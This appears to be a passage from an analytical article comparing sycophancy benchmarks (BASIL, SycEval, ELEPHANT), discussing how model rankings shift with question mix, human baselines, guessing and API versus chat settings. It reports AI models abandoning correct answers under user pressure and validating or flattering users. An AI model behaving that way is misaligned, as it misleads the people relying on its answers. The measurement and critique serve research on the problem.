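The models rank in the same order in both columns. When the pressure came in a second message instead, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude swapped places and the other models kept theirs. Islam and colleagues conclude that the shared questions support their comparison of the models.

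The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them change. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude are half a point apart on their own questions and 10 points apart on the shared ones, so someone choosing between them would learn very little from the first comparison and a good deal from the second. Mistral's rate is about three times Gemini's in one column and nine times in the other.

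Islam and colleagues attribute the lower rates to every model handling the shared questions well. The mix of topics probably contributes too. The stereotype questions, on which all five models gave in least, make up half of the shared set but only 29% to 37% of each model's own questions. GPT-5.4 Mini's own questions included the largest share of them, which may have made it look better than it should have. Weighting the four topics equally for every model would remove this effect without discarding nearly three-quarters of the data.

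A correct first answer also doesn't prove that the model knew it. The medical questions had yes-or-no answers, and GPT-5.4 Mini got 83 of 150 right, barely more than the 75 expected from guessing. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew about 16 and guessed another 67 correctly. A guessing model has good reason to listen to a user who sounds informed, so BASIL's standard would treat much of the resulting shift as justified. Models gave in more often on the medical questions than on any other topic. An auditor could ask each question several times before applying pressure and keep only those that the model consistently answers correctly.

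Another result is harder to explain as rational updating. The models adopted the wrong answer 58% of the time on average when the user simply asserted it, but 45% of the time when the user claimed authority on the subject. A claim of expertise should normally be stronger evidence than a bare assertion, so a rational listener would be expected to adopt the user's answer more often in response to it.

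### Why Gemini ranks both highest and lowest

Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini is the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give up factual answers when the user objects, and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT.

The human baseline can't explain Gemini's rank in *ELEPHANT*, because the benchmark subtracts the same human rate from every model's result on a given set of prompts. If one model validates users 60% of the time and another 80%, they score 38 and 58 points with a human rate of 22%, and 10 and 30 points with a human rate of 50%. A different group of humans would change every model's sycophancy score but not the models' ranking.

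The baseline could matter in SycEval because each model is compared with its own earlier answers, which differ between models. The results on shared questions suggest that this effect is usually too small to move a model from one end of a ranking to the other, but that evidence is indirect because it comes from different models and a different test.

Most of the reversal therefore probably comes from differences in the behaviour measured. A model can be good at correcting a user's arithmetic but poor at telling them they treated a friend badly, or the reverse. Gemini's rank varies even within one benchmark. On the general advice questions in the 2025 version of *ELEPHANT*, the two Mistral models validated users' emotions least, while Gemini scored lowest on the other behaviours. Those scores all used the same questions and human replies.

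The model version also matters. *ELEPHANT* tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the image questions, the newer Gemini 3 Flash gave in least of the five models when the pressure came with the question. Those questions also test whether a model gives up a correct factual answer, so the reversal does not show that Gemini is sycophantic about facts but not about feelings.

To separate the effect of the baseline exactly from that of the behaviour, researchers would have to run the same model versions through both tests, with shared questions for the factual one. They would also have to agree on what they are measuring. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 cover open agreement with a user's factual error, and only 5 cover avoiding discomfort by softening or withholding criticism. In their survey of 106 experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts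 reliably counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic but were divided over softened feedback.

Rankings can even change when the behaviour, the prompts and the scoring all stay the same. In Klem and Peters' results, pooled over the four behaviours in *ELEPHANT* and with no human rate subtracted, the models' rates were:

| Model | Programming interface | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
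| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Claude was the least sycophantic of the four models through the API but the second most sycophantic in the chat product. DeepSeek went from most sycophantic through the API to second least in the chat product.
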